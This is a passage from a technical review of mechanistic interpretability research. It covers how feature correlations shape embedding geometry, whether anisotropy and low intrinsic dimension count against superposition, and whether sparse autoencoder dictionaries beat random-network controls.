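When both words appear and share a direction, each output is exactly right, with half coming from the word itself and half from the other word's interference. Opposite directions give a squared error of 2 when both words appear, so their average loss is 2pc. A shared direction gives a squared error of ½ when only one word appears, so its average loss is p(1 − c). The shared direction has a lower average loss when c is above one third. For rare, independent words, c equals p and is tiny, so opposite directions have a lower average loss, as in the usual account of superposition.

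If two words share a direction, the network cannot distinguish which one appeared. With more words and dimensions, related words can have similar but distinct directions. If the 10,000 words varied in only 1,000 independent ways, a layer of 1,000 dimensions could reproduce them perfectly without a ReLU. The squared lengths of the directions would add up to 1,000, compared with about 10,000 if every word had a direction of length 1. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours this solution. Real text only comes close to meeting this condition, so some harmful interference remains.

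The paper says that a feature is in linear superposition if a linear decoder can recover it to within a chosen tolerance, and in non-linear superposition if only a non-linear decoder can.

Both kinds occurred in the trained networks, and a single word could benefit from helpful overlap while the ReLU removed harmful interference. When "Christmas" was the only word in the input, its output was 0.2. Words such as "December" raised that output, and the other words improved it in 81% of the chunks that contained "Christmas". When similar words appeared without "Christmas", a negative offset and the ReLU prevented a false positive.

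If recovering half of a word's variance counts as success, a network with 800 dimensions represented the 522 most frequent words in linear superposition and another 4,073 in non-linear superposition. The words in non-linear superposition alone outnumbered the dimensions by about five to one, so helpful overlap added to the original mechanism rather than replacing it.

### Clusters, circles and order

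Correlations also produced the kind of map that Mendel describes. In a network with 200 dimensions, words clustered by topic, such as sports or science, and the science words formed separate groups for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions, but adding weight decay restored them. Words fell into sensible clusters even when the network recovered less than 30% of their variance. A direction can therefore indicate what kind of word is present when the network cannot reliably recover the word itself.

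The months formed a circle in a network with 1,000 dimensions, and a linear decoder recovered them almost perfectly (R² = 0.98). To see when such circles appear, the researchers made an artificial set of twelve features with similar correlations. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it placed them in opposite pairs, and with twelve it made them perpendicular.

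Positive correlation alone would explain why the months lie close together. Karkada and colleagues showed that their order arises because months co-occur less often the further apart they are. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* measured this pattern in 17 million words of Wikipedia. Six averages, one for each interval between months, predicted the co-occurrence figures for the 66 individual pairs well (R² = 0.87). Such a summary is much closer to the kind of explanation Mendel asks for than a huge table is. Vectors predicted from these averages had a mean cosine similarity of 0.96 with the learned vectors, compared with 0.35 when the labels were shuffled.

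The same paper applied the method to the 24 major and minor chords in Bach's chorales. Nineteen numbers captured 82% of the variation in a table of 300 distinct entries, and the predicted arrangement had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the learned one. The chords followed the circle of fifths, in which C major is next to G major, not C sharp major. Their order therefore reflected how Bach used them rather than their positions on a keyboard.

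Correlation can explain curvature too. The theory of Karkada and colleagues, which predicts ripples in the circle of months, also predicts that sequences with two ends, such as historical years, form an open curve whose main coordinates are waves of increasing frequency. The vectors learned from Wikipedia match this prediction.

### Whether lack of room is the reason

These two lines of work explain the overlap between related directions differently. In the compressed word lists, the circle disappears when the layer has enough dimensions. Karkada and colleagues, however, derive their circle for embeddings that already have enough dimensions to reproduce the whole co-occurrence table. January and February overlap in these embeddings because they occur with similar words, and adding dimensions would not separate them.

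The difference comes from the task. An autoencoder has to reproduce exactly which words were present, and perpendicular directions are ideal for that. A word embedding has to capture which words occur near each other, so similar words should have similar vectors. Predicting text seems closer to the second task, because similar text often follows "January" and "February".

The autoencoder results may not carry over to language models for another reason. In the word lists, "January" and "February" can both be active in one input, so each can help the network reconstruct the other. In a language model, each activation belongs to one token, which may be "January" or "February" but not both. Related features can still be active together, because the activation also carries information from earlier tokens. But two features that are never active together cannot help the network reconstruct each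 other in this way, even if their words often appear in the same paragraph.

Some arrangements do not come from correlations between inputs. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* includes a network trained to give the compass direction from one American city to another. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no two cities were correlated, yet the learned vectors contained a map. A linear probe predicted the coordinates of cities not used to train it with an R² of 0.98. Keeping only the directions for the coordinates lowered the network's accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing them lowered it to 22%.

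The paper calls such coordinates value-coding features, as opposed to presence-coding features such as "this word appears". A list of a thousand city features would leave the map unexplained, but a list with latitude and longitude would explain it without superposition. This suggests that some of Mendel's unexplained geometry may result from choosing the wrong features. Correlation also cannot be the general theory of arrangement that he hoped might supplement superposition, because the task can produce geometry too.

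### Whether it is still the same hypothesis

The usual definition of superposition, which Templeton and colleagues also use, concerns how many features a layer represents, not how it arranges them, so features arranged in an ordered circle do not contradict it. In that sense, Mendel's title is accurate in placing the geometry outside the hypothesis. His examples refute the further assumption that feature directions overlap only as a side effect of fitting more features than dimensions into a layer.

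The 2026 paper changes the definition more. As Shi and colleagues note, its definition can apply to a set with no more features than dimensions. For example, features for the twelve months of the year in a 1,000-dimensional layer qualify because their directions overlap and a decoder can recover them, even though the layer has room for twelve perpendicular directions.

Linear superposition also has a strict limit. Shi and colleagues show that if d uncorrelated features with equal variance share m dimensions, the best linear decoder loses variance equal to that of d − m features. A linear decoder can recover more features than dimensions only if some features are largely predictable from the others. The 2026 paper therefore describes even principal component analysis, the method that SAEs were meant to improve on, as a form of superposition.

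This broader hypothesis fits more observations but rules out less. Features may overlap because they are related or because the network has too few dimensions to keep them apart, and an overlap alone doesn't show which. The clearest remaining support for the original claim is a network that represents 4,073 words in non-linear superposition in 800 dimensions, though the experimenters chose that network's features.

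## Do low dimension and anisotropy count against superposition?

If a layer is in superposition, thousands of feature directions should be spread over all its dimensions. But measured activations tend to point in similar directions or vary mostly along a few axes, which is called anisotropy. Their intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within the set of activations, also seems to be low. Estimates for layers with 4,096 dimensions are often below 40. If a few dozen numbers are enough to describe an activation, it is unclear why a model with thousands of dimensions would have to squeeze in extra features.

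Part of the conflict comes from two meanings of "dimension". *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (2021), a neuroscience review, distinguishes intrinsic dimension from embedding dimension. A coiled wire has an intrinsic dimension of one, since a single number gives any position along it, but an embedding dimension of three, because the coil extends through three-dimensional space.

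### Four measures

Researchers usually measure anisotropy by average cosine similarity, which is the mean cosine of the angle between random pairs of activations. It is near 0 if the activations point in all directions equally and 1 if they all point the same way.

Two other measures use principal component analysis, which starts by subtracting the average activation. Call the variances along its main axes λ₁, λ₂ and so on. Researchers can count how many axes it takes to reach a chosen share of the total variance, such as 99%. They can also avoid choosing a cut-off by using the participation ratio, as *Intention Collapse* (2026) does:

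participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If 50 axes have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 50. It falls towards 1 as the variance concentrates on one axis.

Estimates of intrinsic dimension usually rely on distances between neighbours. The TwoNN estimator, which Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, use, compares the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the cloud has dimension d and is evenly dense around each point, then

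share of points where r₂/r₁ is greater than μ = μ^(−d)

A point's second-nearest neighbour is typically 41% further away than its nearest in two dimensions, but only 3.5% further in 20. The estimate is the dimension d that best fits the observed ratios of these distances.

These measures can disagree completely. The table compares four invented clouds in a layer of 1,000 dimensions.

| Cloud | Average cosine | Participation ratio | Axes for 99% of variance | Intrinsic dimension |
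|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal variance in every direction | 0 | 1,000 | 990 | 1,000 |
| The same, plus a fixed vector three times as long as a typical activation | 0.9 | 1,000 | 990 | 1,000 |
| Equal variance, except that one axis has 1,000 times as much | 0 | 4 | 981 | 1,000 |
| 2,000 evenly spread features, one active at a time | about 0 | about 1,000 | about 990 | 1 |

Only the last cloud is built by superposition, and it has the lowest intrinsic dimension. Each of its activations lies on one of 2,000 rays from the origin, and one number gives its position along the ray.

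### Where anisotropy comes from

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured the average cosine similarity between activations for random words in three early language models, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. In GPT-2, it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. Ethayarajh described the activations as occupying a narrow cone.

A few coordinates account for most of this anisotropy. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate, so Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, calculated how much each coordinate contributed. In GPT-2's last layer, three of the 768 coordinates accounted for 97% of the average similarity. In XLNet's last layer, one coordinate had an average value of 180, while the others averaged about zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. When they set coordinates to zero one at a time, the coordinates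 that dominated cosine similarity were not the ones that most affected the model's predictions.

*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) found that oversized coordinates also distort cosine similarity in nineteen text encoders. It mentions that single coordinates in large language models can have values in the thousands. But *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* (2023) points out that a model can be highly anisotropic without oversized coordinates.

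Anisotropy also varies between similar models, so a language model evidently does not have to be strongly anisotropic. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) compared the last tokens of different prompts and found an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, but 0.8 in Pythia-6.9B.

Researchers disagree about what causes anisotropy. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) review explanations based on the training objective, rare tokens and attention. They propose that training amplifies certain directions along which activations already vary, and they found that such directions received an unusually large share of the training gradient. They also cite work suggesting that anisotropy is not always a defect, since spreading activations perfectly evenly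 can conflict with sorting them into clusters.

Anisotropy of this kind counts little against the superposition hypothesis. Adding a fixed vector to every activation raises the average cosine similarity between activations but leaves their differences unchanged, and later layers can cancel the vector with an offset. The vector occupies one dimension, and the feature directions in the rest of the space can be as crowded as before.

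Anisotropy does show that activations contain more than rare features. If each activation were a sum of 30 features out of a million, with equal strengths and random directions, the average cosine similarity between two activations would be about 0.00003. A value of 0.2 or 0.8 means that most activations share something, such as a constant vector or a feature that is nearly always active.

### Latents that are active on many tokens

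Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are designed to find sparse features, but they also find components that many tokens share, with some latents active on 10% to 50% of tokens. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether these dense latents are a by-product of training. They took an SAE for layer 25 of the language model Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents did not have this effect, so the density seems to come from the model's activations.

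Many dense latents formed pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent's activation cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a variable that moves both ways along a line. The number of dense latents can therefore be up to twice the number of variables they represent.

Some latents had identifiable roles. Several tracked the token's position in a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. The activity of one pair closely followed the model's uncertainty about the next token, and deleting a latent from this pair changed that uncertainty. Another 21 latents raised or lowered the probability of next tokens that began with a particular letter.

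Other pairs seemed to change meaning from text to text. One pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model with such pairs and used a second model to judge which side of the pair each continuation matched. For the pairs that steered best, the second model's judgment was uncertain in 2–5% of cases when it was given examples from the same text, and in 53–80% when the examples came from other texts. These latents behave more like binding IDs, which mark which facts belong together, than like features with one fixed meaning.

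Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Even so, their results count against the claim that all features are sparse. The results are less of a problem for superposition. The 21 letter latents were 20% of the dense latents in that layer, so the layer had about 100 dense latents, which can span at most about 100 of its 2,304 dimensions. As in the toy models, a real layer could reserve a small part of its space for dense features and pack sparse ones into the rest.

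### What the estimates of intrinsic dimension mean

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, studied five models with 4,096 dimensions per layer. They found that last-token representations from many 20-token passages had intrinsic dimensions on the order of 10. The estimates peaked in the middle layers, grew during training and fell when the researchers shuffled the text. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports similar values, from 5 to 38, in models with 768 to 4,096 dimensions, and *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports peaks of about 19 to 22 in six models with 768 to 2,048 dimensions.

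The estimates depend heavily on the choice of points. Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, found that shuffling raised the dimension, the opposite of what Cheng and colleagues found. Viswanathan and colleagues measured the cloud of tokens within one prompt, whereas Cheng and colleagues used one token from each of many prompts.

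The vocabulary in a sample also affects its measured intrinsic dimension. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) showed this in the model Qwen3-8B. Nouns had a higher measured dimension than prepositions when the sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. With 25 words of each kind and 400 examples per word, prepositions had the higher dimension.

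Occurrences of the same word form clusters, so what the estimate measures depends on how many different words the sample contains. With N samples and neighbourhoods of k points, the change comes at about N/k different words, which is 78 for 10,000 samples and neighbourhoods of 128. With fewer words, a point's neighbours are mostly other uses of the same word and the estimate describes how one word varies with context, whereas with more words it describes how different words are arranged. The same formula predicted the change in all eight models tested.

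Schulte and Rügamer doubt that these methods measure intrinsic dimension. The methods underestimate high dimensions, and the error grows quickly as the true dimension rises. They also proved that passing a cloud of points through a layer of an ordinary network cannot increase its dimension, yet the estimates rise in early layers. This proof is weaker evidence against the methods in language models, because it applies to the activations of all tokens together, and the last token's activation can gain dimensions by taking in information from earlier tokens. Schulte and Rügamer also found that the estimates rise and fall with how evenly variance is spread over the principal axes, so a change in an estimate may reflect only a change in that spread.

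### Why few active features look low-dimensional

A low intrinsic dimension cannot refute superposition by itself, because even an accurate estimate of it would not show how many features a layer has. Suppose a layer has M features and K of them are active on some input. If their strengths change while the same K stay active, the activation moves within a flat region of at most K dimensions. The full set of activations is made up of such regions, one for each set of features that can be active together. Adding features that are inactive on this input creates new regions elsewhere but adds no dimensions to this one. The local dimension is therefore about K, however large M is.

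This reply explains less than it appears to. It implies that estimates of 10 to 40 mean only 10 to 40 features are active at once, but the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet used an average of up to 300 latents per token, so K may be much larger in big models. The argument also depends on neighbouring points having the same active features. If a million features occurred independently, this would hardly ever be true in a sample of 10,000 texts. Nearly all the points would be about equally far apart, so the distance ratios would be very close to 1 and the estimate would be far above 20.

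The low dimension estimates are therefore some evidence that features are not independent. They fit better with groups of features that occur and vary together, which could be strongly correlated sparse features, a few underlying factors, or points on feature manifolds. Superposition does not require features to be independent, but most of the simple calculations in its favour assume that they are.

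### How much room superposition needs

Confinement to a small linear subspace would be a more serious problem, because it would limit the room for nearly perpendicular directions. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, calculated how many dimensions are enough for a simple linear readout. For random directions, strengths of at most 1 and no other noise, every reading is within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ if

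dimensions ≥ (2K/ε²) × ln(2M/δ)

For 30 active features out of a million, an error of at most 0.5 and a 1% risk of failure, the formula gives about 4,600 dimensions. Multiplying the total number of features by a thousand would raise this by only 36%, but doubling the number of active features would double it. If the activations were confined to 200 dimensions, the formula would guarantee accurate readings only when a single feature was active. The bound is conservative, so a real network may need fewer dimensions.

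Lee and colleagues found no such confinement in Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Estimated intrinsic dimension stayed around 10 regardless of layer width, while the number of axes needed for 99% of the variance grew in proportion to the width, into the thousands. This held for both sentences from an artificial grammar and natural text. By contrast, Shai and colleagues' small transformers did settle into a small subspace.

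Sparse superposition would produce a low intrinsic dimension and a high linear one, as in the last row of the table. But a long curve that twists through many dimensions would look similar, as would 1,000 perpendicular features that were rarely active, so this pattern doesn't prove superposition. Even an untrained model can have a high linear dimension. *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA* (Kim, 2026) counted the axes needed to reconstruct neuron activations with an average cosine similarity of 0.99. In a randomly initialised Qwen2.5-3B, the number was about 91% of the layer's width.

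### Low variance and importance

Some linear measures do give very low dimensions. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) examined 25 transformers and found that linear dimension collapsed in the middle layers of some, alongside unusually large outlier activations. One oversized axis can cause such a collapse while the variation along every other axis stays the same, as in the table's third cloud.

Rare features are especially easy to miss in this way, because a feature that is active with probability p at strength s adds variance of about p(1 − p)s². A feature active on half of all tokens adds 0.25s². A thousand features, each active on one token in 100,000, together add only 0.01s², or 4% as much. An analysis that discards the axes with the least variance could lose all thousand, even though each may matter a great deal when it is active.

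Variance is still informative about some things. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) found that simple probes for rhetorical questions worked about as well on the first 64 principal axes as on the full activations, possibly because the property was common in the data. Kim used the number of axes in each layer to decide how many neurons to keep when shrinking four models. The shrunken models' average scores were 0.5, 0.9, 2.3 and 2.5 percentage points higher than those of versions with the same total number of neurons spread evenly over the layers. The number of axes is evidently related to how much capacity a layer needs, but this does not show that any particular low-variance direction is unimportant.

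### Findings that would separate the accounts

Researchers could test for superposition directly by projecting a layer's activations onto a fixed set of axes and finding the fewest axes that preserve the model's predictions, including those on rare subjects. They could then count the features that later layers use separately within that space. If 200 axes were enough, the layer would be in superposition if later layers used 5,000 features, but not if they used only 150, however many latents an SAE found there.

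Researchers could distinguish sparse features from a small set of always-active factors by comparing texts on different subjects. If the features are sparse, texts about chemistry and tennis should vary along partly different axes, and the total number of axes should keep growing as researchers add subjects, until it reaches the width of the layer. Removing the axes specific to chemistry should mainly harm the model's predictions on chemistry texts. If there are only a few shared factors, the same axes should recur in every subject, the total should level off early, and removing any of them should harm predictions on every subject.

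## Do dictionaries find anything that random controls do not?

An SAE returns a dictionary for any set of activations, and among tens of thousands of latents some will look meaningful by luck. Interpretable latents are therefore evidence about what a model has learned only if a dictionary for a model that has learned nothing looks less interpretable. Researchers call such a comparison case a null model. Work on image recognition had already shown the need for one. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues randomised an image classifier's weights and found that some methods for highlighting the pixels it relies on still gave much the same picture.

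### Dictionaries for random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this kind of test on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model
- a model with random weights, drawn to match the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
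- the same, but with the trained embeddings (the vectors for individual tokens) left in place
- the model as it was before training
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that a word had a different vector every time it occurred

The last version sets a floor, because its activations have no consistent relation to the text.

For each SAE, the researchers sampled 100 latents and had Llama 3.1 70B explain each one from texts that activated it. They then gave Llama texts with some tokens marked, and it used the explanation to judge whether those tokens activated the latent. The score is the probability that Llama rates a correctly marked text above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

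In the largest model, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise version stayed near 0.5. The trained and random versions also had broadly similar reconstruction measures. In the smallest model, the random versions scored noticeably lower. Dictionary size may be part of the reason. Each SAE had 64 latents per dimension, or 32,768 latents for the smallest model and 262,144 for the largest. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so only the larger dictionaries had enough latents to give every token its own.

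The latents did differ in how widely their activity was spread over different tokens, which Heap and colleagues measured using entropy. A latent active on only one token has an entropy of zero, and one active evenly over 16 tokens has an entropy of 4 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise this way, which means that many latents responded to only one or a few tokens. Entropy is only a rough sign of abstraction, since the noise version had high entropy too, but it showed a difference that the interpretability scores did not.

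### Why a random network has interpretable latents

Heap and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that the input is already in superposition and a random network preserves it. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z lists the strengths of many sparse features and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The strengths are the same as before, and only the directions have changed. The equation does not cover nonlinear steps, but in a small example with three features in two dimensions, the pattern persisted through a random network with a ReLU.

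The vocabulary alone supplies this kind of structure. Before training, each of the 50,000 tokens has its own random vector in a space of at most 4,096 dimensions, and only one token is present at each position. "The current token is 'serendipitous'" is then a sparse feature with its own direction, and there are far more such features than dimensions. A latent that detects one word in a random network therefore accurately describes that network, even though the feature it detects did not come from training.

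The second explanation is that random networks create sparse structure, or at least amplify it. Heap and colleagues passed word vectors and plain Gaussian noise through an untrained two-layer network. In both cases, SAEs could reconstruct the outputs more sparsely than the inputs. This could explain why SAEs reconstruct the activations of random networks so well, but not why their latents match words, which requires some consistent relation between activations and text. They leave open which explanation matters more.

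### Dictionaries with random parts

Another kind of control keeps the trained model and randomises the dictionary. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first checked whether SAEs find features that are known to exist. They built 100-dimensional artificial activations from 3,200 random feature directions, with about 20 active at a time. They then trained four types of SAE on these activations, each with 3,200 latents. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity to it above 0.8.

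In the more realistic setting, the most common features were active on about one input in 16 and the rarest on about one in 300,000. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active latents per input, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the similar BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 features and still explained about 67% of the variance.

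A dictionary can reconstruct activations well but recover few of the true features, partly because frequent features account for most of the variance. In the realistic setting, the most common 9% of features account for nearly 60% of all feature activity, and the three SAEs found almost no others. Interference between features is also unusually high in this test. By the earlier estimate √(k/m), it is typically about 0.45, compared with 0.09 for 30 active features in 4,096 dimensions. The experiment therefore shows that explained variance does not guarantee recovery, but its 7–9% recovery rate is not an estimate for SAEs in language models. Heap and colleagues found that SAEs recovered the planted features almost perfectly in easier artificial data when the sparsity penalty was right.

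Korznikov and colleagues then turned to real activations, mainly from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They trained ordinary SAEs with 73,728 latents and three restricted kinds. The first kept its decoder directions fixed at random values and learned only the encoder. The second learned its decoder directions too, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. The third kept its encoder directions fixed and learned the decoder and the activation thresholds.

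The researchers compared the dictionaries on several standard tests. For interpretability, one language model described a latent and another used the description to predict which texts would activate it. For sparse probing, a classifier had to recognise a property of a text, such as its language or sentiment, from either one or five latents. For causal editing, they copied latent values from one word to another to change a single fact, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. A trained mask chose which latents to copy.

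The best restricted dictionaries nearly matched the ordinary ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing with one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The last two of these scores come from different restricted dictionaries, and none of the three kept up on everything:

| BatchTopK dictionary | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
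|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Directions near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

These dictionaries are also less random than they sound. A vector that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with any other direction it is trained towards, whereas two random directions in this layer typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Restricting the decoder also leaves the encoder free to learn. Interpretability and probing scores depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, so their holding up is not very surprising. With a random encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability.

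The scores are also close partly because the tests are poor at detecting differences. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) repeated the common tests on a single dictionary for the same layer of Gemma. On probing with one latent, scores from two single runs must be about 0.035 apart for the difference to be reliable, which is more than the gap between 0.69 and 0.72. Two other common tests, which remove selected latents and measure the effect on a classifier, could give SAEs lower scores the longer they trained. The most reliable test was a version of probing with 113 datasets instead of five. In Korznikov and colleagues' results for layer 19, every dictionary scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on causal editing, so that test barely separated them.

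Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

### Controls that trained dictionaries pass

Some comparisons do separate trained networks from random ones. Bricken and colleagues found clearly higher interpretability scores for their trained one-layer model than for a randomised copy, which fits the gap in the smallest Pythia model. The clearest case is a 2024 study, described by Shi and colleagues, in which Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on a transformer that had learned to predict chess moves and used the latents to reconstruct the board. The best dictionaries scored 0.85, compared with 0.01 for dictionaries from a random transformer. Linear probes on the trained model scored 0.98, so the dictionaries missed some of the board information in the model.

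Heap and colleagues reply that chess differs from language, where meaningful concepts tend to be rare. A probably more important difference is that a single move reveals little about the board, so a network has to combine many moves, whereas a single word already reveals a lot about a text's meaning. Even so, the chess researchers had to rule out shortcuts. At an early layer where probes found little information about the board, the dictionaries still scored 0.52, because many pieces were on their starting squares. When they excluded those squares, the score fell to 0.01.

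Random dictionaries also do badly on some tasks. Shi and colleagues report that dictionaries with frozen random parts fall behind when only a few latents may be edited to change which name GPT-2 fills in at the end of a sentence. Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, used latents to match items across systems, such as the same theorem written for two different proof checkers. They represented each item by its active latents and gave rare latents more weight. Each item scored 1 if its correct match was ranked first, ½ if it was ranked second and so on, and the scores were averaged. In matching Lean theorems to their Metamath versions, the trained dictionary scored 0.661 and a random one of the same width and sparsity scored 0.146. The random dictionary did worse on every task. But without the extra weight for rare latents,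 the trained dictionary scored only 0.095 on the same theorems, so its advantage depended on giving less weight to the latents that most items share. Trained latents also scored higher than random directions in *SAE-Audit* (2026), on predictions about clinical trials.

But a random direction is easy to beat. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) tested 15 dictionaries by steering a model of astronomical data. All 15 beat random changes of the same size, which achieved 13% of the intended effect. Only two beat the difference between two group averages, which achieved 64%, and only one beat principal component analysis.

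A stricter control imitates the latents. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) took the 512 most active latents from a dictionary for Pythia-70M and made an artificial copy of each. The copies had the same correlations with one another as the originals but carried no extra information about whether a film review was positive. A classifier then received both sets, and a latent passed if the classifier relied on it clearly more than on its copy. 129 latents passed, with a target of at most 10% false discoveries. Enkhbayar concludes that the rest represent noise or spurious correlations. This goes too far, because a real latent for dates should fail a test about sentiment. The 10% target is also only approximate, because the copies follow a bell curve and real latents do not.

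Passing this test shows that a latent is related to a label, but not that the model uses the latent. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested for both, using SAEs for two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. The researchers labelled each latent with the next token most over-represented when the latent was active, and required that token to be more than four times as common as usual. All 16 artificial latents, including random directions and scrambled copies, failed to meet this requirement.

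They then removed strongly associated latents one at a time and checked whether the model became worse at predicting the associated token in particular. This happened for 45% of the 405 latents they could evaluate, but for only 0.5% of comparison latents that were about equally active and had different labels. The labels were therefore far better than chance. Some latents may have failed because the test missed their effects. In the smaller model, the test detected 90% of directions chosen to affect the token, but this check did not work reliably in the larger model. Adding a latent where it was normally inactive had the expected effect in 65% of cases.

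### Structure in the data that the model ignores

A latent that no random dictionary would contain may still describe the text better than it describes the model. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (January 2025) distinguishes "features of the activations", which explain how activations are distributed, from "features of the model", which the model's computations use.

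One of its examples is a model that receives two numbers, x and y, and treats them as unrelated, although the points (x, y) in the data lie on a complicated curve. The activations will contain that curve, or a distorted version of it, and an SAE can find it even though the model does not use it. Real text also contains regularities that a model has no capacity to learn, and many of them could pass through its layers in the same way. A random network is the extreme case, since it has learned to use none of them.

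Computation can also leave by-products in a model's activations. Suppose ten neurons together approximate x², and the next layer uses only the one weighted sum of them that gives the answer. The other nine dimensions of the neurons' activity also vary with x, so an SAE may describe them too. Its latents might look related to the task, but we can't tell from the activations alone which direction the model uses.

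Readers replied that steering can test for this, as with the Golden Gate Bridge latent. The authors accepted that their argument was not conclusive, but pointed out that if researchers need information about later computation to find the right features, decomposing a single layer's activations is not enough. This seems right, though SAEs are still useful for finding candidates to test.

Agreement between models also does not show that dictionaries find more than random controls do. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) paired latents from different models that were active on the same tokens. These latents were arranged more similarly in the two models than randomly paired ones. This rules out chance, but the similarity could come from the text, since two random networks given the same text would both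 have latents for single words, and those would also match.

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed* recommends using information from several layers or decomposing the weights directly. Using more layers is not enough by itself, because a layer that only rotates the curve leaves its shape unchanged. Shi and colleagues describe a later method that splits a model's weights into components. For any one input, removing most of these components should not change the output. Researchers have applied the method to a language model with 67 million parameters, but removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant components still changed the output drastically.

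### Metrics, method and hypothesis

Dictionaries for random networks can score about as well on average interpretability and explained variance as dictionaries for trained networks. High scores on these metrics therefore don't show that a dictionary has found features the model learned, although researchers commonly use them as evidence of this.

The case against SAEs as a method is weaker. SAEs recovered chess positions that random networks did not contain, and removing particular SAE latents had specific effects that removing other, equally active latents rarely had. SAEs can still miss most of the features in a layer that has many, and simpler methods are sometimes better for steering a model.

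None of these experiments is direct evidence against the superposition hypothesis. Korznikov and colleagues put their artificial features in superposition by design, so their result shows only that SAEs can fail to find features when superposition is present. The first explanation for the random-network results even relies on superposition in the input.

The controls do weaken one argument for the hypothesis, which infers superposition from the number of interpretable latents. A random network can have more interpretable latents than dimensions just because its vocabulary is large, so a large number does not show that training packed features together. A better count would include only latents whose removal has a specific effect that matched controls lack. In the Pythia experiment, at most about 60 latents per layer passed this test. Each layer has at least 768 dimensions, but the researchers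 selected only 150 latents from each, so the count could not have exceeded the number of dimensions.

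## What does the dictionary objective impose?

Random controls can show that a dictionary reflects something a network learned, but not that each latent matches a feature, because the training objective also affects which latents appear. Even when activations are built from known features and an SAE reconstructs them perfectly, its latents can differ from those features.

### Splitting and absorption

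In the 2023 one-layer study, a small dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. A larger dictionary replaced it with separate latents for base64 digits, base64 letters and base64-encoded ASCII text. Researchers call this feature splitting. The loss of the general latent is puzzling because a network could easily represent "base64" as well as the narrower kinds, and a larger dictionary has more room for both.

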